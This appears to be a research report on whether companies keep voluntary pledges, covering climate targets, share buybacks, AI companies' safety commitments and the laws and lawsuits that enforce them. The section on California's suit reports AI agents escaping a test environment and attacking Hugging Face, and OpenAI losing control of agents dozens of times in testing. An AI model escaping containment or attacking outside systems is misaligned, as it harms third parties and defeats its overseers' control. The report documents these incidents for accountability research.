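A firm might, for example, announce a target in 2016, report progress in 2017 and 2018, and leave it out from 2019 onwards. The researchers excluded firms that had stopped answering the CDP questionnaire altogether, so the disappeared firms were still filling it in but no longer mentioned the target.

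Of the firms, 633 (61%) achieved their targets, 88 (9%) failed, and 320 (31%) had targets that disappeared. The study put a firm with several targets in the last group only if it had neither achieved nor failed any of them, so the study understates how many individual targets disappeared.

However, "disappeared" describes what a firm told CDP, and it may have told the public more elsewhere. *Accountability of Corporate Emissions Reduction Targets* (Jiang, Kim and Lu, 2023), an earlier version of the study, describes two firms that gave some notice. Hyundai Motor told CDP that it had moved its target year to 2030 and 2050. Finnair had promised to improve its emissions intensity by 17% between 2013 and 2020, but was only 54% of the way there in 2019. It warned in that year's sustainability report that it expected to miss the target, then never reported the result. The researchers searched for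 news and press releases about every firm but collected sustainability reports only for the 88 that failed, so some of the 320 may have published their results in a report.

The pandemic explains little of this, since only 15% of the disappeared firms dropped out in 2020. Many of the 320 disappeared firms were probably hiding a failure. If the 63.2% that would have missed their absolute targets is typical of all 320, about 200 failures went unreported on top of the 88 reported ones, and the true failure rate was about 28% instead of 9%.

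### Which targets disappeared

Firms whose targets disappeared had often fallen behind first. In the 2023 version, Jiang and colleagues compared each firm's yearly progress with a straight line from the start of the target to its end. After adjusting for size, profitability, industry and other differences, they found that firms whose targets disappeared were about nine percentage points more likely to be behind schedule in a given year than firms that met their targets. That gap is large, since only about 10% of yearly observations across all firms were behind schedule.

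The published study also includes simple comparisons between groups of firms:

| Groups compared | Share of firms whose targets disappeared |
|---|---|
| High-emitting and low-emitting industries | 34% and 25% |
| Energy and health care | 39% and 24% |
| European Union and United States | 35% and 22% |
| Countries with and without mandatory environmental disclosure | 34% and 22% |

The energy figure covers only 28 firms, but chance alone would rarely produce differences as large as the other three. The groups also differ in many other ways, so the table doesn't show that, for example, being in Europe makes a firm more likely to drop a target. Targets disappeared less often in countries with a freer press and among firms whose emissions got more coverage. Firms with more ambitious targets were no more likely to miss them.

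The last row of the table is surprising, because a disclosure law should make it harder to drop a target quietly. Jiang and colleagues suggest that under closer scrutiny, quietly dropping a target may harm a firm less than reporting a miss. Alternatively, firms in countries without such laws may be more willing to claim success they haven't achieved.

### Credit for announcing, no penalty for failing

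The press covered the announcement of these targets at 89 firms but the outcome at only 51. Twelve firms issued press releases about their results, and all twelve had met their targets.

Announcing a target also improved a firm's long-term media sentiment and its environmental scores from two rating agencies. In the 2023 version, which covers a wider set of targets announced between 2010 and 2021, the gains were 1.3% for media sentiment and 2.1% and 3.9% for the two scores. These gains are small, and share prices did not change in response to the announcements.

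Firms that missed their targets saw no significant change in share price, media sentiment, environmental scores or the number of environmental proposals from shareholders, except that one agency, MSCI, gave lower scores to firms that had missed easy targets. Firms whose targets disappeared also faced no clear penalty. In the earlier cost comparison, this means that both an open withdrawal (W) and a quiet exit (p × L) cost almost nothing, so a firm saved money by dropping any target that was expensive to meet. However, only 88 firms in the study missed their targets, so it could have failed to detect a modest penalty.

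The three failures the press reported were by FedEx, Kraft Heinz and Gildan Activewear. Kraft Heinz's shares fell 5.8% relative to the market, and FedEx's fell 4.2%, from the day before an article with the failure in its headline to ten days after. Both companies faced environmental proposals from shareholders the following year. Other news may have moved the two share prices, but the pattern suggests that firms escaped punishment because their failures went unnoticed rather than because nobody cared.

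Firms that set their first targets later tended to have worse environmental records. Jiang and colleagues think some of these firms may have seen that nobody checked whether targets were met, and so announced targets they did not intend to meet. Another possible explanation is that the firms with the best records set targets earlier.

### Share buybacks that never happened

A company that buys back its own shares returns cash to its shareholders. Its board approves a plan to buy up to a certain number of shares, usually without saying when, and the share price tends to rise on the news. *Decoupling Policy from Practice* (Westphal and Zajac, 2001) used these plans to test Meyer and Rowan's idea of decoupling. It covered 544 plans that 412 large American companies adopted between September 1986 and December 1990, and followed purchases for five years after each plan. In an average year, a company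 with a plan bought only 9% of the shares it could have bought under it.

Three things predicted that a company would buy less:

- **A powerful chief executive:** The researchers combined four signs of power over the board: serving longer than the directors, having been in office when most of them joined, chairing the board, and facing directors who owned little stock.
- **Connections to companies that had done the same:** Purchases were lower if a company shared directors with others that had announced buybacks and not carried them out. The same was true of companies linked indirectly, through the board of a bank or other financial institution.
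- **Experience with another unused policy:** Companies that had adopted incentive plans for their chief executives and then granted little or nothing under them also bought back fewer shares. A company's own record on buybacks was a weaker predictor.

The connections and past experience mattered more where the chief executive was powerful. Westphal and Zajac think directors and managers learn from these examples that a company can take the credit for a policy without carrying it out.

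The effects were statistically significant but mostly small. An increase of one standard deviation in the chief executive's power lowered purchases by about 0.4 percentage points a year. Purchases differed by about two points between companies with ties only to companies that bought everything they had announced and those with ties only to companies that bought nothing. Westphal and Zajac used one-tailed tests, which make it easier to find an effect in the predicted direction.

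They expected that large investors such as pension funds might hold companies to their plans. Instead, companies with more of these investors bought back slightly less stock, although this link weakened in the fuller models. These investors may have been satisfied with the announcement alone.

A buyback plan is a looser promise than most safety pledges. Simkovic (2007), in *The Effect of Enhanced Disclosure on Open Market Stock Repurchases*, points out that announcing one gives a company the option to buy shares but does not commit it to buying. The company may have a good reason to keep its cash, such as an unexpected lawsuit or a new research project. Westphal and Zajac argue that such surprises would be unlikely to vary with the makeup of the board, so they can't easily explain the pattern.

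### What happened when companies had to report their purchases

Until 2004, American companies did not have to disclose how many shares they had bought back. Simkovic cites one estimate that 43% of companies bought fewer shares within three years than they had announced, and another that 27% bought none within four years. In 2004, the Securities and Exchange Commission began requiring companies to report every quarter how many shares they had bought each month, the average price they paid, and how many more they could buy under the plan.

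Simkovic followed the 365 buyback programmes announced in 2004. After 20 months, the average programme was 80.3% complete, compared with 62.6% in research on programmes from before the rule. The comparison is imperfect because the earlier researchers had to estimate purchases or rely on companies that volunteered the figures. Companies may also have had more cash to spend in 2004.

Bonaimé (2015), in *Mandatory Disclosure and Firm Behavior*, also found that companies completed more of their plans after the rule, but that they announced significantly fewer plans and slightly smaller ones. Part of the improvement may therefore have come from promising less. A similar rule for safety features might lead companies to announce fewer of them, which would be a loss only if the companies would have delivered the features they stopped announcing.

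A company's past record helps predict whether it will follow through. In *Repurchases, Reputation, and Returns* (Bonaimé, 2012), companies that had completed more of their earlier buybacks also completed more of their current ones, and investors responded better to their announcements. Westphal and Zajac found no sign that investors had become more sceptical of buyback plans as evidence of unfulfilled plans accumulated. Both findings can be right if investors judge individual companies by their records but don't grow more sceptical of buyback plans in general.

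The buyback rule seems to have worked better than the environmental disclosure laws in the climate study, possibly because it required companies to report how much of each buyback plan remained. Jiang and colleagues note in their 2023 version that the environmental laws may not have required companies to report on their targets. If so, a company could comply by publishing its emissions every year and say nothing about a target it had dropped. Like the buyback rule, the carmakers' agreement on emergency braking tracked the promise itself, with yearly figures for each company.

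### The 2023 White House commitments

Sixteen companies made the voluntary AI commitments to the White House. Seven signed in July 2023, eight more that September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight commitments were to test their models, share information about risks, protect model weights, reward outsiders who report flaws, help people recognise AI-generated content, report publicly on their models, research risks to society, and apply AI to major social problems.

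Wang and colleagues divided the commitments into 30 indicators, keeping the original wording. A company got a point for each indicator that its own published documents satisfied, and the researchers ignored leaks and news reports. Two of them separately scored all 480 combinations of company and indicator. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, though Apple had signed only five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. The scores reflect what the companies had disclosed by 31 December 2024, and many have published much more since.

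A score of zero means the researchers found no adequate public evidence, not that the company broke its promise. Companies scored worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero. (The paper's results section gives 22.9%, which is too high to fit the individual scores.) But the companies had promised to protect their weights, not to publish how they did it, and describing the defences in detail could help a thief. Some signatories also build few models of their own. A company with a zero may have excellent security or none. Only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything, so a zero on one of its indicators is closer to evidence of a breach.

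Similarly, a point doesn't prove that a company kept its promise. Companies averaged 92% on marking AI-generated content, partly because those that made no audio or images got full marks automatically. Meta got a point for protecting children because it worked with child-safety organisations, although the researchers noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of abuse. OpenAI got a point for advancing safety research, even though it had disbanded its Superalignment team that year.

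The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for developers of the most advanced models, averaged 74%, compared with 41% for the other ten companies. Companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and those that signed in September averaged 45%. The July signatories were the six forum members and Inflection. Inflection scored 37%, which suggests that signing early made little difference by itself. The forum's members may have scored well because they are large companies with staff to write reports, or because most of the commitments suited their business.

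A single set of scores can't show whether companies were abandoning their commitments. If the researchers had looked for evidence in early March 2025, when Anthropic's commitments were missing from its website, they might have scored the company lower even if its practices had not changed.

### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers more recent evidence, up to 3 June 2026. Seven reviewers graded nine AI companies in six areas, using information on 37 indicators. Anthropic received a C+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C, and Meta received a D+. The Chinese companies Z.ai and Alibaba each received a D−, while xAI, China's DeepSeek and France's Mistral failed.

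The index reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or voided pledges to pause on their own if their models approached certain danger thresholds. Among companies that had made such a pledge, the share that retreated was probably much higher than four in nine, because a company that never made the pledge could not weaken it. The Future of Life Institute notes, for example, that Z.ai, Alibaba and DeepSeek had published no safety framework at all. The finding covers open changes as well as quiet ones. Anthropic, for instance, had announced that it was dropping its pause commitment.

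All four companies, including Google, once banned military uses of their models but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. Reviewers objected to these reversals as well.

The grades are a poor guide to whether companies keep their promises. Anthropic came first despite withdrawing its pause commitment, and the companies without a framework did much worse. At least in these grades, weakening a framework hurt a company less than never having one. The reviewers also chose their own weights, and the institute kept their individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't tell how much the reviewers agreed.

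Axios points out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action against catastrophic AI risks, and that several of the reviewers share its concerns. Mistral objected that the index penalises companies that release their model weights, because their customers decide how to deploy the models and can add their own safety controls. That objection is reasonable for a grade on how safely a company deploys its models, but Mistral is still responsible for writing its own safety framework.

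The four lowest-ranked companies, Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, did not answer the institute's survey. Their grades may be lower partly because the reviewers had less information about them, much as Wang and colleagues scored silence as zero. These objections apply less to the finding on pause pledges, since anyone can compare the companies' published frameworks.

### Which predictors have statistical support

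| Possible predictor | Evidence from the counts | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The promise has become hard to keep | Firms with disappeared targets had more often fallen behind; high-emitting industries had more disappearances | Good for climate targets |
| Few outsiders are watching | Fewer disappearances with more press coverage; more completed buybacks after companies had to report them | Fairly good |
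| Connected companies have done the same | Less buying by companies that shared directors with others that had not followed through | Moderate, from one study |
| The chief executive dominates the board | Less buying under powerful chief executives | Moderate, but a small effect |
| The company has a poor record | Past completion of buybacks predicted current completion | Moderate |
| The target was too ambitious | No link with failed climate targets | None found |
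| The promise was vague or had no date | Every climate target had a number and a date | Not tested |
| The promise lost its sponsor | No study compared companies before and after a sponsor left | Not tested |
| Competition increased or political demand faded | No study measured either | Not tested |

Nearly all of this evidence is correlational. Only the studies of the buyback rule compare companies before and after a change the companies did not choose, so these studies are the best evidence that monitoring affects what companies do.

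In Westphal and Zajac's data, companies followed through less on promised buybacks when the chief executive had been in office longer than most of the board. This complicates the idea that promises lapse when a sponsor leaves. A long-serving chief executive may have more reason to remember a promise, but also more freedom to ignore it. The studies did not identify who had championed each buyback, so they can't separate the two effects.

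### From emissions targets to safety features

The 31% of firms whose climate targets disappeared can't be used to estimate how often companies drop promised safety features. Emissions targets come with a number and a final date, and CDP asks companies about them every year. Most safety promises have none of these, which should make them easier to drop without comment. But users and researchers can test some safety features directly, and reporters watch the largest technology companies much more closely than a typical industrial firm, which should make those promises harder to drop unnoticed. Nobody has measured which effect is larger.

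A researcher can settle whether a company met a 2020 emissions target with one check after the deadline. A safety feature has to keep working for as long as people use the product, and one that passes its first check may be gone a year later, so a count of features would need repeated tests.

The finding that companies gain from an announcement and lose little by failing to follow through probably applies to safety pledges better than any of the percentages do. It appears in research on both emissions and corporate finance, and it depends only on how many people hear the announcement and how few learn the outcome, whatever the company promised. The effect of regular reporting should also apply to safety pledges with a measurable result. It is harder to see how it would apply to a pledge to "empower" a safety team, which a company could report as kept whatever it had done.

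Researchers will be able to track a new set of pledges from the start. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed further voluntary commitments at the White House, according to *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). All but xAI had also made the 2023 commitments. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making such commitments, companies publish a report on what they have done about each one. Reports on the new accord would be due at the end of March 2027.

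## Contracts, company filings and law as evidence and enforcement

A company that publishes a safety promise can usually drop it without breaking any law. Other people can enforce the promise only if it became part of a contract, the company made it to someone who reasonably acted on it, the company's statements about it were misleading, or a court order or statute requires the company to keep it. Legal duties can also expose a change that nobody can challenge in court, as when OpenAI's tax filing showed the removal of the word "safely".

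### Contracts with suppliers and customers

A contract mainly protects the people who signed it. Luminar could claim damages under its supply contract when Volvo cut back on lidar, but the contract gave drivers no right to a safer car.

A seller's advertising can become part of its contract with the buyer. Under the sales law of nearly every American state, a factual claim or promise about a product counts as a warranty if it was part of the basis of the sale. A buyer could enforce a promise that "lidar comes as standard" much more easily than a claim of "up to 20 per cent" fewer accidents.

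Under a 2019 European Union directive, what a buyer may reasonably expect depends partly on the manufacturer's public statements. A seller can avoid responsibility for a statement if it was corrected before the sale in the same way it was made, or a comparable way. This is close to Tatlow's standard for climate pledges, which requires a change to be as visible as the original announcement. Volvo made payments to EX90 owners over a feature that never arrived, but that doesn't show a court would have ordered it to pay.

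People who use a free app are in a weaker position, since the terms of service usually let the company change or remove features. A promise made to an individual user can still bind the company. Cecilia Barnes asked Yahoo for months to take down fake profiles that her former boyfriend had posted with nude pictures of her. A Yahoo executive phoned and said she would take the matter to the responsible team herself, but two months later the profiles were still up. In 2009 a federal appeals court ruled that Barnes could sue over that promise. Section 230, a law that shields online services from most claims about what their users post, blocked her negligence claim but not this one. The court added that a general policy of monitoring content would not have been enough, and most of the promises in the earlier cases were general ones.

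### What companies must tell investors

Companies whose shares trade publicly in the United States must report certain events, including the end of a major contract, to the Securities and Exchange Commission within four business days. That is why Luminar disclosed Volvo's notice of termination so quickly. The duty covers what would matter to a reasonable investor, so drivers benefited only incidentally. A company may never have to report that it dropped a cheap safety feature, however much parents rely on it.

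Investors can also take action if a company misleads them about a safeguard. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $100 million to settle Securities and Exchange Commission charges over Cambridge Analytica, a political consulting firm that had misused Facebook users' data. For more than two years Facebook had told investors that such misuse might happen when it knew it already had. By the same reasoning, a company should not warn that it "may" fail to meet a safety commitment after it has stopped trying to meet it.

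But investors need to have lost money to sue, and the climate study found that share prices barely moved when firms missed their targets. General warnings are also easy to write. Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that Anthropic, in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, warned of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" over its chatbots. Investors learn from this warning that lawsuits could be expensive, but not whether the company is keeping any particular promise.

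### Deceptive statements and consent orders

The US Federal Trade Commission can act against deceptive business practices. Under a policy it adopted in 1983, a practice is deceptive if it meets three conditions:

1. The company made a statement, or left something out, in a way that is likely to mislead.
2. A consumer acting reasonably in the circumstances would take it the wrong way.
3. The point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what people buy or do.

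The commission doesn't have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

The case against a company that drops a safety feature depends largely on what the company says afterward. If it removes a parental alert but keeps advertising it, the case is fairly simple. If it deletes the advertisement the same day, its website is still accurate, and the commission would have to argue that the company misled existing users by not telling them about the change. Promises about future features are even harder to enforce, because a company that honestly intended to build a tool and later changed its mind made no false statement at the time.

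The Federal Trade Commission usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive statement. In 2004 it acted against Gateway Learning, which had promised not to share its customers' data, rented the data to marketers anyway, and then rewrote its privacy policy to allow this. Gateway gave up the $4,608 it had earned from renting the data. The commission typically obtains a consent order, a settlement that the company accepts without admitting wrongdoing and that often lasts 20 years. A company that breaks the order can face heavy fines.

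Twitter accepted such an order in 2011, after hackers got into users' accounts. The order barred it from misleading people about how it protected their private information. From 2013 to 2019, Twitter asked users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, but also used them to target advertising. More than 140 million people supplied these details. In May 2022, Twitter agreed to pay $150 million and accepted a stricter order.

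The order did not prevent the misuse, which went on for about six years despite a requirement for outside security assessments every two years. Twitter itself disclosed the practice in 2019. The new order may have worked better. According to the commission, Musk told staff in late 2022 to give outside writers full access to the company's systems, and long-serving security employees limited that access because they feared full access would breach the order. An order can therefore help staff keep a promise after the people who first backed it have left. But an order covers only its own subject, and this one did not cover the suicide-prevention prompt that Twitter removed seven months after signing the order.

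State law sometimes lets individuals sue over misleading safety claims. Yolo, an app for sending anonymous messages on Snapchat, told users it would ban people who harassed others and reveal their identities. It had about ten employees and ten million users. The family of Carson Bride, a teenager who died by suicide in 2020 after receiving abusive messages, said Yolo never did this and did not respond when they asked for help. In August 2024 a federal appeals court let the misrepresentation claims proceed but rejected claims that the app's design was defective. The court did not decide whether Yolo had misled anyone, but its ruling means Section 230 does not automatically protect a company that advertises a safeguard it fails to provide.

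### The terms for OpenAI's restructuring

American states supervise charities, so OpenAI needed two attorneys general to accept its plan to become a more conventional business. Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, both set terms in October 2025. The main ones concern who makes decisions about safety:

- The non-profit appoints the directors of the business and can remove them.
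- On questions of safety and security, those directors may consider only OpenAI's mission, and not the interests of shareholders.
- The non-profit's safety committee can require extra precautions and can halt the release of a model.
- The committee's chair sits on the non-profit's board but not on the board of the business.
- OpenAI must give the attorneys general advance notice of significant changes to how it is governed.

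When OpenAI needed their consent, the two attorneys general used that leverage to turn the general aim of putting safety ahead of profit into specific duties. Neither accused the company of breaking a promise. The terms don't specify how much OpenAI must spend on safety, so they don't restore the lapsed compute pledge. Outsiders also can't see how the committee uses its power, so if it never halts a release, they can't tell whether every release was safe or the committee was reluctant to act.

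### The states' settlement with Meta

In August 2026, a few days into a trial, Meta settled a case that most American states had brought over harm to children. News From The States' *Meta to pay 47 states up to $17.1B* (2026) reports that 47 states, the District of Columbia and several territories will share the money. The headline of Deese's *Meta agrees to settle claims with 29 states over addictive platforms* (2026) gives a lower number, perhaps because it counts only the states taking part in the trial.

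The states accused Meta of designing addictive products and hiding what it knew about them. Their original 2023 complaint also alleged that Meta had misled the public about how safe its apps were, but the case did not centre on safety tools that Meta had announced and then dropped.

Even so, the product terms cover much of the same ground as those tools. Smalley (2026), in *Meta pledges to overhaul kids’ safety protections, pay $17 billion*, lists them as California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, described them:

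| Meta's voluntary tool | What became of it | Settlement term for users under 18 |
|---|---|---|
| Reminders to take a break | Testers saw no prompt in 2025; Meta later said the reminders were on by default | At most two hours a day on Meta's apps |
| Nighttime nudges to close the app | Testers could not trigger any | No use between midnight and 6 a.m. |
| A setting to hide like counts | Users had to choose it | No likes or other reactions visible on their own posts |

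The new terms specify hours and leave out the hidden conditions that made the nudges hard to test, so anyone with a teenager's account can check whether Instagram still works at 1 a.m. The limits also don't depend on parents switching anything on. That matters because fewer than 10% of teenagers' Instagram accounts had parental supervision enabled at the end of 2022, according to the California State Assembly's *Online Safety Controls* (2026).

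States normally ask a court to enter a settlement like this as a judgment, so they can return to the judge if the company breaks it. Meta could no longer drop the midnight block as it could a feature it had only announced. However, the terms will protect only teenagers Meta identifies as under 18, and the states had also accused it of relying on the ages children gave for themselves.

### California's suit against OpenAI

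In July 2026, AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little human direction, escaped from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents ran on experimental OpenAI models. About 700 of them took part over two and a half days, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). California Attorney General Rob Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI at the end of September and sued the company on 16 November.

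This lawsuit does allege broken public assurances. In the *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, Bonta's office alleges that OpenAI repeatedly told the public that it monitored its models closely and tested them in secure environments. It says these statements were misleading because OpenAI had not followed its own internal policies and had missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents were escaping. OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face days later. No court has yet tested these allegations.

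The investigation has already produced evidence that page monitors and product testers could not have found. According to the complaint, OpenAI admitted to the Attorney General's Office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents. Even with a subpoena, the state obtained only part of the record. It accuses OpenAI of refusing to describe all the incidents and of providing mostly public information and redacted messages.

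OpenAI says it is isolating its test environments more thoroughly, restricting their internet access and adding monitoring. These are new safety promises about internal work, which outsiders can't easily check. If the state gets the court orders it is seeking, they could require such measures.

The state is also asking for $2,500 per violation from each defendant. The total could be large because California courts can count every misleading communication as a separate violation. In 2022 an appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh implants, at $1,250 per violation.

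Florida was the first state to sue OpenAI. In *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*, the state's attorney general accuses the company of concealing serious risks of ChatGPT and suppressing internal safety warnings. He bases the complaint on Florida's law against deceptive practices and asks the court to hold Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, personally liable.

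### Laws on AI safety frameworks

Deception law applies to whatever a company chooses to say. California went further in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), known as SB 53, which has required the largest AI developers since January 2026 to publish a safety framework and comply with it. The law covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. Its main duties are these:

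- **Content:** The framework must describe how the company handles ten subjects, including danger thresholds, outside assessment and the security of model weights.
- **Changes:** If the company makes a material modification, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.
- **Releases:** When it releases a new model, it must publish summaries of its risk assessments and of the other steps it took under the framework.
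- **Statements:** It must not make materially false or misleading claims about complying with the framework, unless it made them reasonably and in good faith.

Only the state's attorney general can sue under these provisions, for up to $1 million per violation. This restriction may be why a private class action over the Hugging Face attack, which Duball describes, relies on a law against computer intrusion instead.

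SB 53 does not stop a company from weakening its framework. A company could remove a test in March, publish the new text and a reason in April, and comply with the law throughout. The law discourages companies from breaking a promise that is still in the published framework and from changing the framework without publishing the change, but it does little to discourage them from withdrawing a promise openly.

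The law also makes it more likely that someone will notice a breach. A developer may not use a contract to stop employees who manage the most serious risks from reporting violations to the authorities, and it must give them an anonymous way to report internally. OpenAI's old agreements with departing staff, which put their equity at risk if they criticised the company, would be much harder to use against such a report. But the protection covers only reports to authorities and to certain managers, not interviews with journalists, who broke the story of the compute pledge. The reports are also exempt from public-records requests.

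In the European Union, the code of practice for general-purpose AI plays a similar role. Signing it is voluntary, but it is one way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act, which binds them whether or not they sign. According to Zhu's summary, signatories must assess their framework at least once a year, add a changelog saying how and why it changed, and send each update to the EU's AI Office within five business days. The AI Office can therefore compare versions even if a company removes the old one from its website.

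### The first alleged breach of SB 53

In February 2026 The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had broken the new law when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. It was the first model OpenAI had treated as "High" risk in cybersecurity, though the company said it had no definitive evidence that the model had reached that threshold. According to The Midas Project, OpenAI's framework required safeguards at that level to protect against a model deceiving its developers or hiding its abilities, and OpenAI did not appear to have put them in place.

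In *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), OpenAI said the extra safeguards were needed only if a model combined high cyber risk with the ability to work independently for long periods, which it believed this model lacked. It conceded that the framework was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified it in the report published with the model. Nathan Calvin of Encode, an AI policy group, said the wording was not ambiguous. The Midas Project said OpenAI should have clarified the rule before the release.

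OpenAI also had no definitive test of whether a model can work independently for long periods, so it relied on substitute tests and its own staff's judgement. It had a large say in both what the framework required and whether the model met the condition. The later explanation could count as a material modification if it narrowed the original rule rather than stating what the rule had always meant. OpenAI would have had to publish and justify such a modification.

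The attorney general's office would not confirm or deny that it was investigating, and it does not appear to have announced any finding since. The caption of its November suit cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53, so the allegation remains unresolved. Tyler Johnston of The Midas Project called it especially embarrassing because the law requires so little. He said a company has to adopt a "voluntary safety plan" of its choice and be honest about it.

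### A reason or a list of changes

Zhu argues that both sets of rules require the wrong document, because a justification explains why a framework changed, but readers also need to know what changed. A company could write that it had "made the safeguards more flexible in light of experience" and give a sincere reason, without revealing that it had dropped a test for one kind of weapon. The EU's changelog has to say "how" the framework changed, but Zhu thinks a similarly general description could meet that requirement. He proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment, say whether each change strengthened or weakened it, and let readers check the list against the text.

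The early evidence doesn't suggest that California's SB 53 has made revisions easier to follow. On the strict measure, companies failed to clearly announce 60% of the material changes in three revisions published before the law took effect, and 67% in five published afterwards. Only two companies appear in both groups, and Anthropic's rate rose while Google DeepMind's fell. Eight revisions are too few to rule out a modest effect in either direction.

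A company could bury a serious change in a list of a hundred trivial ones, as Zhu acknowledges. Readers also need the old text to check the list against. Anthropic has a separate compliance framework whose wording on revisions closely follows SB 53. Its changelog describes four versions between December 2025 and July 2026, but the company has removed the first three from its website, so outsiders can't verify the changes it describes. Requiring companies to keep old versions online would solve that problem at almost no cost.

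### The White House accord

The September 2026 accord has no comparable legal force. It calls for internal controls, a team to oversee them, outside audits and a board committee to review progress. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Duball notes that the government announced no way to enforce it.

The original text had no dates. In early December the companies agreed to a schedule, which Stan (2026) gives in *AI labs agree to hire external safety auditors by 31 December*:

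| Date | Commitment | What would show that a company had kept it |
|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | A named team, though its staff and powers could stay private |
| 31 December 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name |
| 31 December 2026 | Announce a roadmap for technical safety controls | The roadmap itself |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The standards, if the company publishes them |
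| 31 January 2027 | Aim to hold a board committee meeting on compliance | Little, since the promise is only to "aim" |

The dates make a lapse easier to spot, as the date for OpenAI's Media Manager did. But the auditors have no deadline for finishing, and a company could hire one on December 31 and never publish a result. Twitter's experience under its first consent order is a reason not to expect too much from audits alone.

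None of these commitments is legally binding, but false statements about them may break the law. A company that falsely announced it had hired an auditor could face a deception claim, and a developer covered by SB 53 could breach that law's ban on misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A company that missed the deadline and said nothing would be legally safer than one that lied about meeting it.

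### Do companies promise less when promises bind?

Critics of enforcement argue that companies will respond by promising less. Bonaimé found that this happened to some extent after the American rule on share buybacks, when companies announced fewer and smaller plans. The EU's code of practice on disinformation is another test, because it began as a voluntary agreement and later gained legal weight.

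Platforms, advertisers and fact-checkers signed a strengthened version of the code in June 2022. It had 44 commitments and 128 measures, and each company chose which ones to accept. In February 2025 the European Commission approved turning it into a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, from 1 July that year. The largest platforms would then have to pay for independent yearly audits of the commitments they had signed.

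Before the change took effect, the platforms submitted new lists of the measures they accepted. The research group Democracy Reporting International counted about 31% fewer measures than in 2022, with especially large cuts to fact-checking. Google told the Commission in January 2025 that it would withdraw from all of the code's fact-checking commitments. Twitter had left the code in May 2023.

The timing supports the critics, but other things had changed besides the prospect of audits. Meta had just announced the end of its American fact-checking programme, in a political climate that had turned against such work. Google was planning to stop carrying political advertising in the EU because of a separate law, so its promises about political adverts were largely irrelevant. Fact-checkers had also complained for some time that platforms were not keeping the commitments they had signed. When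 a company withdraws from a promise it wasn't keeping, counting that withdrawal overstates the protection the public loses, and the public gets a more accurate picture of what the company will do. About two-thirds of the measures survived.

AI safety frameworks don't show the same retreat so far. Before SB 53 took effect, 78% of the changes to existing commitments in Zhu's data loosened them, compared with 72% afterward. If the law had driven companies to promise less, that share should have risen. This is weak evidence, because companies knew the law was coming and may have adjusted early. The percentages also give all promises equal weight, and Anthropic withdrew its pause commitment less than two months after the law took effect, though it gave other reasons.

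A company can refuse to sign a voluntary code, as Meta did in July 2025 with the EU's code for general-purpose AI. SB 53, by contrast, requires every large developer to publish a framework. But the law lets each company decide how strict its framework should be, so a developer that sets strict rules for itself takes on more legal risk than one that sets lax rules. Lawmakers could reduce that disadvantage by setting minimum requirements for everyone.

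Fortune (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was asking California to strengthen SB 53, which the company had lobbied against. The request came a month after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. An expert told the magazine that tougher requirements might also protect OpenAI's lead by hindering competitors.
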